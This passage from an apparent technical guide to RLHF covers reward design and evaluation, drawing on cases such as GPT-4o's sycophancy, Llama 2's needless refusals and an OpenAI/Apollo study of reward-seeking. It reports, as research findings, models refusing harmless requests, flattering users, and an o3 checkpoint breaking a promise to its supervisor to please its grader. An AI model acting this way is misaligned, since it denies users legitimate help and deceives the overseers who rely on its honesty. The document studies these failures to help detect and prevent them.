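The company therefore had to decide whether a few testers' subjective doubts justified holding back an update with good results. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users and later said this was "the wrong call".

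The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. In such tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are better. Similarly, the Meta model that kept saying goodbye received the most Love reactions of the three versions. When user approval is one of the rewards, developers need other evidence to decide whether to release a model.

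OpenAI monitored the new model for two days after the rollout. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as the company wanted, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before a conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The longer account, published on 2 May, promised changes to the release process:

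- Problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality can block a launch, even if the only evidence is indirect or subjective and the A/B test looks good.
- Evaluations of sycophancy become part of the process, along with better tests of whether models follow the Model Spec.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates first go to users who volunteer to try them and give feedback.
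- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

The first promise matters most for the decision that went wrong, because it allows testers' doubts to stop a release when the measurements disagree.

### A reward for one personality

A reward can also change a model's answers to prompts on which it has no weight. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless but persistent example. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to include them. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

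The numbers did not seem alarming until a larger increase came with GPT-5.4. The company then found that the words were concentrated in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instruction to use playful language in the personality's system prompt explained part of the difference. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

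This still didn't explain the goblins in other conversations, because the reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI therefore tracked the words during training with and without that prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, which suggests that the habit spread from the model's Nerdy training to its other answers. The same weights produce every answer, and nothing in the training penalised goblins outside the Nerdy prompt.

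Reusing the model's answers may have strengthened the habit. Developers often put answers from one model into the SFT or preference data for later training, so a rewarded tic can become an example to copy. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's SFT data, along with other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

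A small preference can grow quickly in such a loop. Suppose creature words earn an extra 0.05 points and β is 0.05. Training then multiplies the odds of using them by about 2.7. If each model learned only from the previous model's answers and was then trained with the same reward, a word that appeared in 0.1% of answers would appear in about 0.3% after one cycle, 0.7% after two and 2% after three. Real training mixes in other data, which would slow the growth.

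OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words out of training data. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it had the habit more strongly than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress the habit.

The comparison of answers to the same task is good evidence that the reward favoured creature words, but OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without that reward to measure how much of the effect it caused. A developer who notices a strange habit in a model can easily copy the method by collecting answers with and without the habit, scoring both groups with each reward separately, and seeing which reward favours it. This requires keeping the individual scores, because the combined reward may hide the cause.

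### Refusals in Llama 2

The best-known complaint about early RLHF was that it made models refuse harmless requests. Lambert's usual example is Llama 2 Chat, which Meta released in 2023. When asked how to kill a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program, the model replied that it could not explain how to harm "Linux processes or any other living being".

Meta had trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the reinforcement learning stage combined them with a rule:

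reward = safety score, if the prompt is tagged as risky or the safety score is below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

Meta then rescaled the result and subtracted the KL penalty. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, and the threshold caught 55% of all unsafe answers.

With this rule, helpfulness doesn't count when the safety score takes over. Suppose the word "kill" leads the safety model to give a correct answer about Linux a safety score of 0.12, although its helpfulness score is 0.9. A refusal scores 0.98 on safety and 0.2 on helpfulness. The correct answer gets a reward of 0.12 and the refusal gets 0.2, so training favours the refusal. A weighted sum with 70% on helpfulness would give the correct answer 0.67 and the refusal 0.43. But the same weights could also reward a harmful answer that was detailed and useful, which Meta's rule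 was meant to prevent.

Changing the amount of safety data has a similar effect to changing a weight. Meta trained six versions of the model with the same helpfulness data, about 900,000 examples, and between none and all of about 100,000 safety examples. More safety data greatly improved the answers to risky prompts, as scored by the safety model, and the average helpfulness score stayed the same. But false refusals became more frequent. This was hard to see on the ordinary helpfulness prompts, where they made up only about 0.05% of answers even with all the safety data. They were much more common on 210 prompts that sounded dangerous but were harmless, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack".

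Lambert argues that over-refusal came from an overly cautious period of development, when safety was one of the things RLHF could really steer, rather than from the method itself. In his view, the problem faded quickly. Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* notes that developers can use preference data to discourage refusals on borderline prompts. If the comparisons include harmless questions about killing a process, with a useful answer preferred to a refusal, the reward model can learn to distinguish such questions from harmful requests.

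The evidence largely supports this view. Refusals increased with the share of safety data, and reinforcement learning optimizes for whichever balance the developer rewards. Some refusals may also have come from another step, in which Meta fine-tuned the model on answers the model had written with a safety instruction in its prompt. Meta limited this step to adversarial prompts because it could cause more false refusals on ordinary ones. The method still contributes to false refusals, however, because a learned reward model can classify a harmless request as dangerous when it contains an alarming word. A better safety model can reduce both false refusals and unsafe answers, while changing the weights of the reward signals reduces one but increases the other.

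### Rewarding beneficial traits

The transfer that spread the goblins can also help developers. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tested this at OpenAI by replacing 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with synthetic conversations. These were designed to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, caution about risk and openness to correction, and each came with written criteria for a good response. The researchers compared the resulting model with one trained from the same starting point, with the same amount of compute, on the usual data alone.

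The new model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking, safety, health and similar subjects. The average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

Three further versions help to identify the cause.

| Conversations in the 5% | What the reward favoured | Result compared with the usual training |
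|---|---|---|
| Health only | Beneficial traits | Better on 17 of 19 evaluations, 14 of them significantly; gains extended to subjects other than health |
| Everything except health and science | Beneficial traits | Better on health and mental health evaluations |
| All subjects | General helpfulness and following instructions | No significant improvement on any of 10 representative evaluations |

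The last row is the most relevant to reward weighting. The conversations were the same as in the main experiment, where seven of those 10 evaluations improved significantly, so the gains came from what the reward favoured rather than from the extra conversations. Training on health alone also made the model less likely to cheat on impossible coding tasks, raising its score for avoiding this from 0.136 to 0.400, although the added data contained no coding.

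The new model scored the same or higher on the researchers' tests of science, mathematics, programming and instruction following, but it refused more often. Refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat, and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, where refusing is sometimes right. The extra refusals don't explain the main result, because the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers looked only at prompts that both models had answered. But they are a drawback for ordinary users, and a developer adding such a reward would have to watch for them.

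The new model was also harder to push into bad behaviour. When both models were prompted to act as a careless medical adviser, the usual model's average score on five health and mental health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the new model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt to act as a careful adviser helped both about equally.

The study shows that a small share of the training data can have broad effects if its reward targets the right thing. It used written criteria instead of people's comparisons, so it is evidence about combining rewards in general more than about learning from raters. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that the evaluations may share underlying features with the traits they trained, and they see this as part of their hypothesis that much good behaviour depends on a few broad tendencies.

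### Learning to please the grader

A model can earn a high reward by doing what its developers want, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second tendency reward-seeking. It is broader than reward hacking, since a reward-seeking model may never exploit a flaw. A model can also learn to exploit a particular flaw without any idea of a grader.

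The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They make two copies of the model and fine-tune each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards feature f and another authority, such as the company's leadership, wants the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two. The measure is

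gap = rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the other authority wants f

The gap is zero for a model that follows neither the grader's preference nor the user's, and positive for one that follows the grader's over the user's. The two preferences need to conflict because a model that learned only the grader's preference might otherwise treat it as the user's too.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only with that tool.

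| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's dishonesty rate of 87% was close to its rate before the extra fine-tuning, so the invented documents did not create the dishonesty. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty lowered the rate. A test involving falsified reports showed a similar pattern. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour also grew during training for harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, though it grew only weakly on some evaluations. Gaps between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little, so the model was not simply becoming more responsive to authority in general.

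This training resembles RLHF in that both train the policy on scores for its own answers, and a reward model is a grader in the paper's sense. But the o3 run focused on capabilities and had no safety training, and the invented documents described an automatic code grader like those used with verifiable rewards. Coding tasks often contain clear signs of what the grader checks, such as unit tests, while a chat prompt usually gives fewer clues about what a rater would like. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF may be most aware of rewards in conversation, but they tested mostly short programming tasks. They also studied only one training run, so the size of the effect in RLHF is unknown.

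If RLHF does produce the same tendency, adding another reward may achieve less than it appears to. A model rewarded for honesty might become more honest in general, or only when it expects a grader to check, and its scores could rise equally either way. Jagadeesh and colleagues considered a similar explanation for their own results, that the model had learned to recognise tests and behave better in them. To check, they looked separately at 16 evaluations built from real ChatGPT use or user reports, which should look less like tests. The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all 53 evaluations. They conclude that the improvement is not confined to artificial prompts, but do not rule out that recognising tests contributed to it.

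## Evaluating the trained model

A higher reward shows only that the policy has learned to produce answers the reward model scores highly. To find out whether the policy has improved, a team can start by having people compare its answers with the SFT model's.

### Blind comparison with the SFT model

In a blind comparison, the RLHF model and the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model answer the same held-out prompts, and raters choose the better answer without knowing which model wrote it. The answers appear in random order because raters may favour the one they read first. Comparing against the SFT model isolates the effect of RLHF, whereas a win over the base model could come from either stage of training. The prompts should resemble what users will ask, and the raters should not be the people who supplied the training comparisons.

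The policy's win rate is the share of prompts on which raters prefer its answer. For a win rate p on n prompts, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Prompts | Margin of error | Plausible range for a measured 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.9 points | 48–62% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 52–58% |
| 5,000 | 1.4 points | 54–56% |

A policy that beats the SFT model on 55% of 200 prompts could still be slightly worse overall. A team needs about 780 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, and about 4,900 to have the same chance of detecting 52%. Having five people judge each of 200 prompts is less informative than having 1,000 prompts judged once each, because the 200 may happen to suit one of the models.

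Random mistakes by raters pull the win rate towards 50%. If the policy's answer is better on 60% of prompts and each rater is right 84% of the time, the measured win rate will be about 57%. Shared mistakes are more dangerous because they can make a model appear better when it has not improved, as when Wen and colleagues' models learned to defend wrong answers. Where correct answers are known, the team should measure accuracy separately.

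An overall win rate can hide a loss on one type of prompt. If the prompts are evenly split between chat and programming, a policy that wins 70% of comparisons on chat and 40% on programming has an overall win rate of 55%.

### AI judges and long answers

Human comparisons are too slow and expensive to repeat for every version of a model, so developers often use an AI judge between rounds of human comparisons. AlpacaEval, a popular test of this kind, has 805 prompts. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) set out to correct an earlier version of the test. In that version, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each of the tested model's answers with one from GPT-4 Turbo itself. The judge gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average over all prompts is the win rate.

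The judge strongly favoured long answers. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against itself by definition, but telling it to answer in as much detail as possible raised its score to 64.3%, and telling it to be concise lowered the score to 22.9%.

Dubois and colleagues correct for this with a regression that predicts the judge's choices:

P(judge prefers the model) = σ(model term + length term + prompt term)

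The length term depends on how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and levels off for large differences. The prompt term allows for some prompts being harder than others. Setting the length term to zero after fitting all three terms gives an estimate of what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. Suppose a model's own term is −0.5, its extra length adds 0.76 and the prompt term is zero. The judge then prefers the model's answer 56% of the time, but the corrected win rate is 38%.

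With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models.

The correction changed the rankings of several small models that had appeared to beat GPT-4. Two of those in the table are fine-tuned versions of Mistral, an open model, and one of them also used best-of-16 sampling.

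| Model | Average length (characters) | Original win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1,365 | 23.6% | 38.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% |
| Snorkel's Mistral, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Contextual AI's Mistral | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% |

In another of Lambert's examples, an April 2024 paper on a method called Direct Nash Optimization reported that a 7-billion-parameter model outscored versions of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Lambert argues that no model of that size could match GPT-4 across a broad range of tests at the time, and that such models did not perform as well in real use.

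A win rate corrected for length can still be gamed. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. Dubois and colleagues also exploited the correction itself by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and leaving intact only good ones about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the poor results to shortness and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length term reduced this to 12.2%.

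AI judges have biases besides length. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that they put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge or instruction following. Judges have improved since then, but a team can easily check its own by giving it a few hundred pairs that people have already compared, showing each pair in both orders, and measuring agreement separately for pairs where people preferred the shorter answer. The judge should also differ from the model that supplied the reward, for the same reason that a held-out reward model should.

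### The Llama 4 leaderboard score

A high score is of little use if it belongs to a different model from the one released. Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reported a rating of 1417 on LMArena's Chatbot Arena, which put the model second on the leaderboard. Arena ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

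The announcement attributed the rating to "an experimental chat version", which was not the version Meta had made available to download. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental model consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this model "to optimize for human preference", and that LMArena was updating its policies (quoted in Willison, 2025). The rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Lambert recounts that the released version came far down the leaderboard when LMArena ranked it.

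The votes were evidence that people liked the experimental model's answers, but they were of little use for judging the model that developers could download. A team can make the same mistake by accident if it tests one checkpoint and releases another, or changes the system prompt after testing. The safest course is to record the exact weights, system prompt and sampling settings for every result, and repeat the main tests on the version that will be released.

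### Loss of variety

A policy can win most comparisons and still give nearly the same answer whenever a prompt is repeated. Comparing one answer per prompt can't reveal this, so the team has to sample several answers to each prompt.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts from models based on LLaMA 7B and measured how much the answers varied in wording, meaning and logical content. To score variety in meaning, they used a separate model to convert each answer into a list of numbers, then subtracted the average similarity between the lists from one. RLHF models performed better than SFT models, including on inputs unlike the training data, but their answers to the same prompt were much less varied. On some measures, their answers to different prompts were also more alike.

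Later work suggests that preference training isn't always the main cause of lost variety in a model's outputs. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured variety at each training stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, on 15 tasks. The table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

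| Olmo 3 model | SFT | DPO | Final reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its variety during SFT, which used reasoning examples written by only two other models. The Instruct model, whose examples came from more sources, lost less variety during SFT but more during DPO. RL-Zero stayed varied but was much less capable, with 50–61% accuracy on school mathematics, compared with 93% for Think.

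Some loss of variety is welcome, because wrong answers differ from one another and a better model gives fewer of them. To exclude this effect, Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss again using only correct answers. Less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a programming test, but 57–64% remained on mathematics and 83% on tasks with precise instructions.

Whether the remaining loss of variety matters depends on the use. In creative writing, an AI judge used in place of human raters preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, though variety had fallen by 63%. Someone who wants ten different ideas would be worse off with these models. Less variety also weakens majority voting, in which a program samples several answers and keeps the most common. Voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on school mathematics by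 24 points and Think's by only 0.4. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the most common answer was often the misconception.

On creative writing, the Think model's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting distinct words and phrases would have missed much of this loss of variety in meaning.

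### Overconfidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. According to the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), base models' probabilities are often well calibrated, but RLHF models may lose this calibration.

The formula for the best policy suggests why training can harm calibration even if the reward is perfect. Suppose A is the right answer to 70% of a group of similar questions and B is right for the other 30%, and the reference model can't distinguish the two kinds. It is calibrated, so it answers A 70% of the time. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, A's average reward is 0.4 higher than B's. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by e⁴, or about 55, and the policy then answers A 99% of the time. It is right more often than before, but its probability for A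 no longer matches the 70% chance that A is correct.

The confidence a model states to users can go wrong separately from its internal probabilities if the reward model gives higher scores to a confident tone. To check stated confidence, a team can ask the model several hundred questions with known answers, have it give a percentage confidence with each answer, and compare confidence with accuracy in each confidence band. With 100 answers in a band, accuracy near 80% has a margin of error of about eight points, so only large gaps are meaningful. The team should also run this test on the SFT model, since it may already be overconfident.

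### Lower scores in mathematics and code

Preference training can also damage skills that the comparisons barely covered. Lambert quotes a 2023 report that DPO improved human preference ratings of Alibaba's Qwen models but lowered their benchmark scores. The team should therefore run the same tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge on the SFT model and the policy.

Small changes in these scores are often noise, because a model that samples its answers gets a slightly different score on each run. In *Lecture 12*, Lambert gives the standard deviation of scores across repeated runs, measured on 14 models during the development of Olmo 3. Two single runs of the same model would differ by more than 2.77 times this standard deviation only about 5% of the time.

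| Benchmark | Standard deviation between runs | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.48 | 4.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 1.24 | 3.4 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 0.88 | 2.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming, average of 10 runs) | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| MATH | 0.25 | 0.7 |

By this standard, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct's gain on IFEval during DPO, from 81.7 to 82.0, is too small to distinguish from variation between runs. Its drop on LiveCodeBench, from 20.0 to 18.8, was probably real, though the final stage then raised the score to 29.5. These thresholds cover only variation between runs, and using a different set of questions would add further variation.

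Even a real fall in the score may not mean the model has lost skill. Lambert notes that a formatting mismatch can take a model's score from 60% to nearly zero because the grading program can't find the answer. Faults in the software that runs the model can also lower the score. Three bugs in vLLM kept the success rate of one model's tool calls below 20%, and fixing them raised it to 99.9% with the same weights. Reading 20 or 30 failed answers is therefore a good first step.

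Gains in test scores need checking because the training data may contain the test questions. The Tülu 3 team found such overlaps in popular open datasets, including between the UltraFeedback training data and the TruthfulQA benchmark. Searching for shared runs of words catches direct copies. Changing the numbers in a mathematics problem can show whether the model solves it or has memorised the answer.

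### Choosing between checkpoints

By this point a team often has several versions of the policy, each best at something different. In the Olmo 3 team's DPO experiments, scores for chat and logic puzzles peaked at about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, then fell while the AIME 2024 score was still rising, so no single stopping point was best for all three.

For Olmo 3 Instruct, the developers started reinforcement learning from two DPO versions. One had the best average score, and the other scored slightly lower but seemed better when people tried it. They ranked the resulting checkpoints by average score and broke ties by giving more weight to tests on which longer answers don't help, to avoid favouring a long-winded model. Finally, they examined answer length and tried the leading candidates by hand. The 32-billion-parameter model they released had a lower chat score than its DPO version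 but was far better at mathematics.

Averaging test scores involves a value judgement, because adding a fourth mathematics test, for example, gives mathematics more weight. A team can instead set minimum scores in advance and choose the best checkpoint that meets them all. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a small Tamil-first model, describes such a rule. A checkpoint had to stay within one point of an earlier version on translation, match or beat it at using tools, and pass every test on its identity and on users in crisis. The developers would then take the earliest qualifying checkpoint within two points of the best chat score.

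No checkpoint passed. Several failed on a single item, in which a user falsely claimed that the model had earlier said it was Gemma, and the model accepted the claim. The developers made an exception to the rule by waiving that item, chose the earliest suitable checkpoint, and reported that the fault remains in the released model.

Choosing the highest of many scores also exaggerates the winner's quality. Suppose ten checkpoints are all exactly as good as the SFT model, and a team tests each against it on a separate set of 200 prompts. The highest measured win rate will average about 55% by luck alone. The final comparison therefore needs prompts that weren't used to choose the checkpoint. Agaram's developers settled on their final candidate before generating any answers to a sealed set of test prompts.

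### Tests for known faults

General comparisons contain few prompts that would expose sycophancy or needless refusal, so each of these problems needs its own test. OpenAI had no dedicated test for sycophancy when it released the April 2025 version of GPT-4o.

To test for sycophancy, a team can ask the model each factual question in three ways: neutrally, with the user stating the right answer, and with the user stating a wrong one. If accuracy is 80% on the neutral version and 55% when the user is wrong, the user's opinion has lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points. The version in which the user is right shows whether the model has instead learned to contradict people.

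Tests of needless refusal, such as XSTest, use harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They need a matching set of harmful requests, because a model that refused nothing would get a perfect score on the harmless ones. If refusals fall from 12% to 4% on harmless prompts and from 95% to 80% on harmful ones, the model has become more compliant in general, but not necessarily better at telling the two apart. Refusal can also depend on the subject. Meta reports that Llama 4 refused less than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3.

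The fewer prompts a model is tested on, the less a perfect score shows about its failure rate. If a model fails none of n independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Passing all of 300 tests is therefore consistent with a failure rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million conversations.

### Looking for unknown faults

Nobody can write a test for a fault they haven't thought of, so people also have to use the model freely and read what it writes. The Olmo 3 team compared different limits on answer length during reinforcement learning, and the scores hardly changed. But two of the configurations behaved badly in an internal demo, and the team did not use them.

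If a fault appears in 1% of answers, someone who reads 100 has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and someone who reads 300 has a 95% chance. They must also recognise it as a fault, which is easier when they read the policy's answers beside the SFT model's, because new habits stand out. Lambert lists habits common in over-optimised models, including stock openings such as "Certainly!", repetition, hedging and excessive apology.

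Automated testing can free human experts to look for new risks. Meta, for example, covers known risks with a program called GOAT, which imitates moderately skilled attackers over several turns of conversation.

People's impressions have become more important as benchmark scores have converged. Lambert says that when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, their headline scores differed very little, and people learned which to use by working with them. It is hard to decide how much an impression should count against good measurements. A team can settle this beforehand by naming who may delay a release and what evidence they need. It can also turn each confirmed fault into a targeted test for the next version.

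### From symptom to cause

Once a team has found a fault, it must find which training step caused it. The table lists the most likely source of each common symptom and an easy first check. The training logs can then help confirm the cause.

| Symptom | Likely faulty step | First check |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is hardly different from the SFT model | Reward model gives similar answers nearly equal scores, or β is too high | Spread of reward scores among answers to the same prompt |
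| Reward rose, but people see no improvement | Overoptimisation | Human comparison of earlier saved versions |
| The policy wins only when its answers are longer | Comparisons or reward model favour length | Reward scores for the same answers with padding added |
| People approve more, but accuracy is unchanged | Raters cannot see the errors | Raters' error rate on questions with known answers |
| The model agrees with false claims | Raters' bias, or a reward for user approval | Each reward's score for an agreeing answer and a correction |
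| The model refuses harmless requests | Safety reward or safety data | Each reward's score for a refusal and a useful answer |
| Answers to a prompt are nearly identical | Narrow SFT examples, or too much optimisation | Variety of the SFT model's answers |
| The model sounds certain when it is wrong | Reward model favours a confident tone | Reward scores after changing only the stated confidence |
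| Mathematics or programming scores fall | Answer format, or preference training that damaged the skill | Failed answers, then scores after each stage |
| Answers run on to the length limit | End token handled wrongly | Share of answers with an end token, starting with the SFT model |
| An odd word or phrase keeps appearing | One of several rewards, or reused model answers | Each reward's score for answers with and without it |
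| Test results are good, but users complain | Tested and released versions differ, or the tests miss the fault | Weights, system prompt and sampling settings in use |
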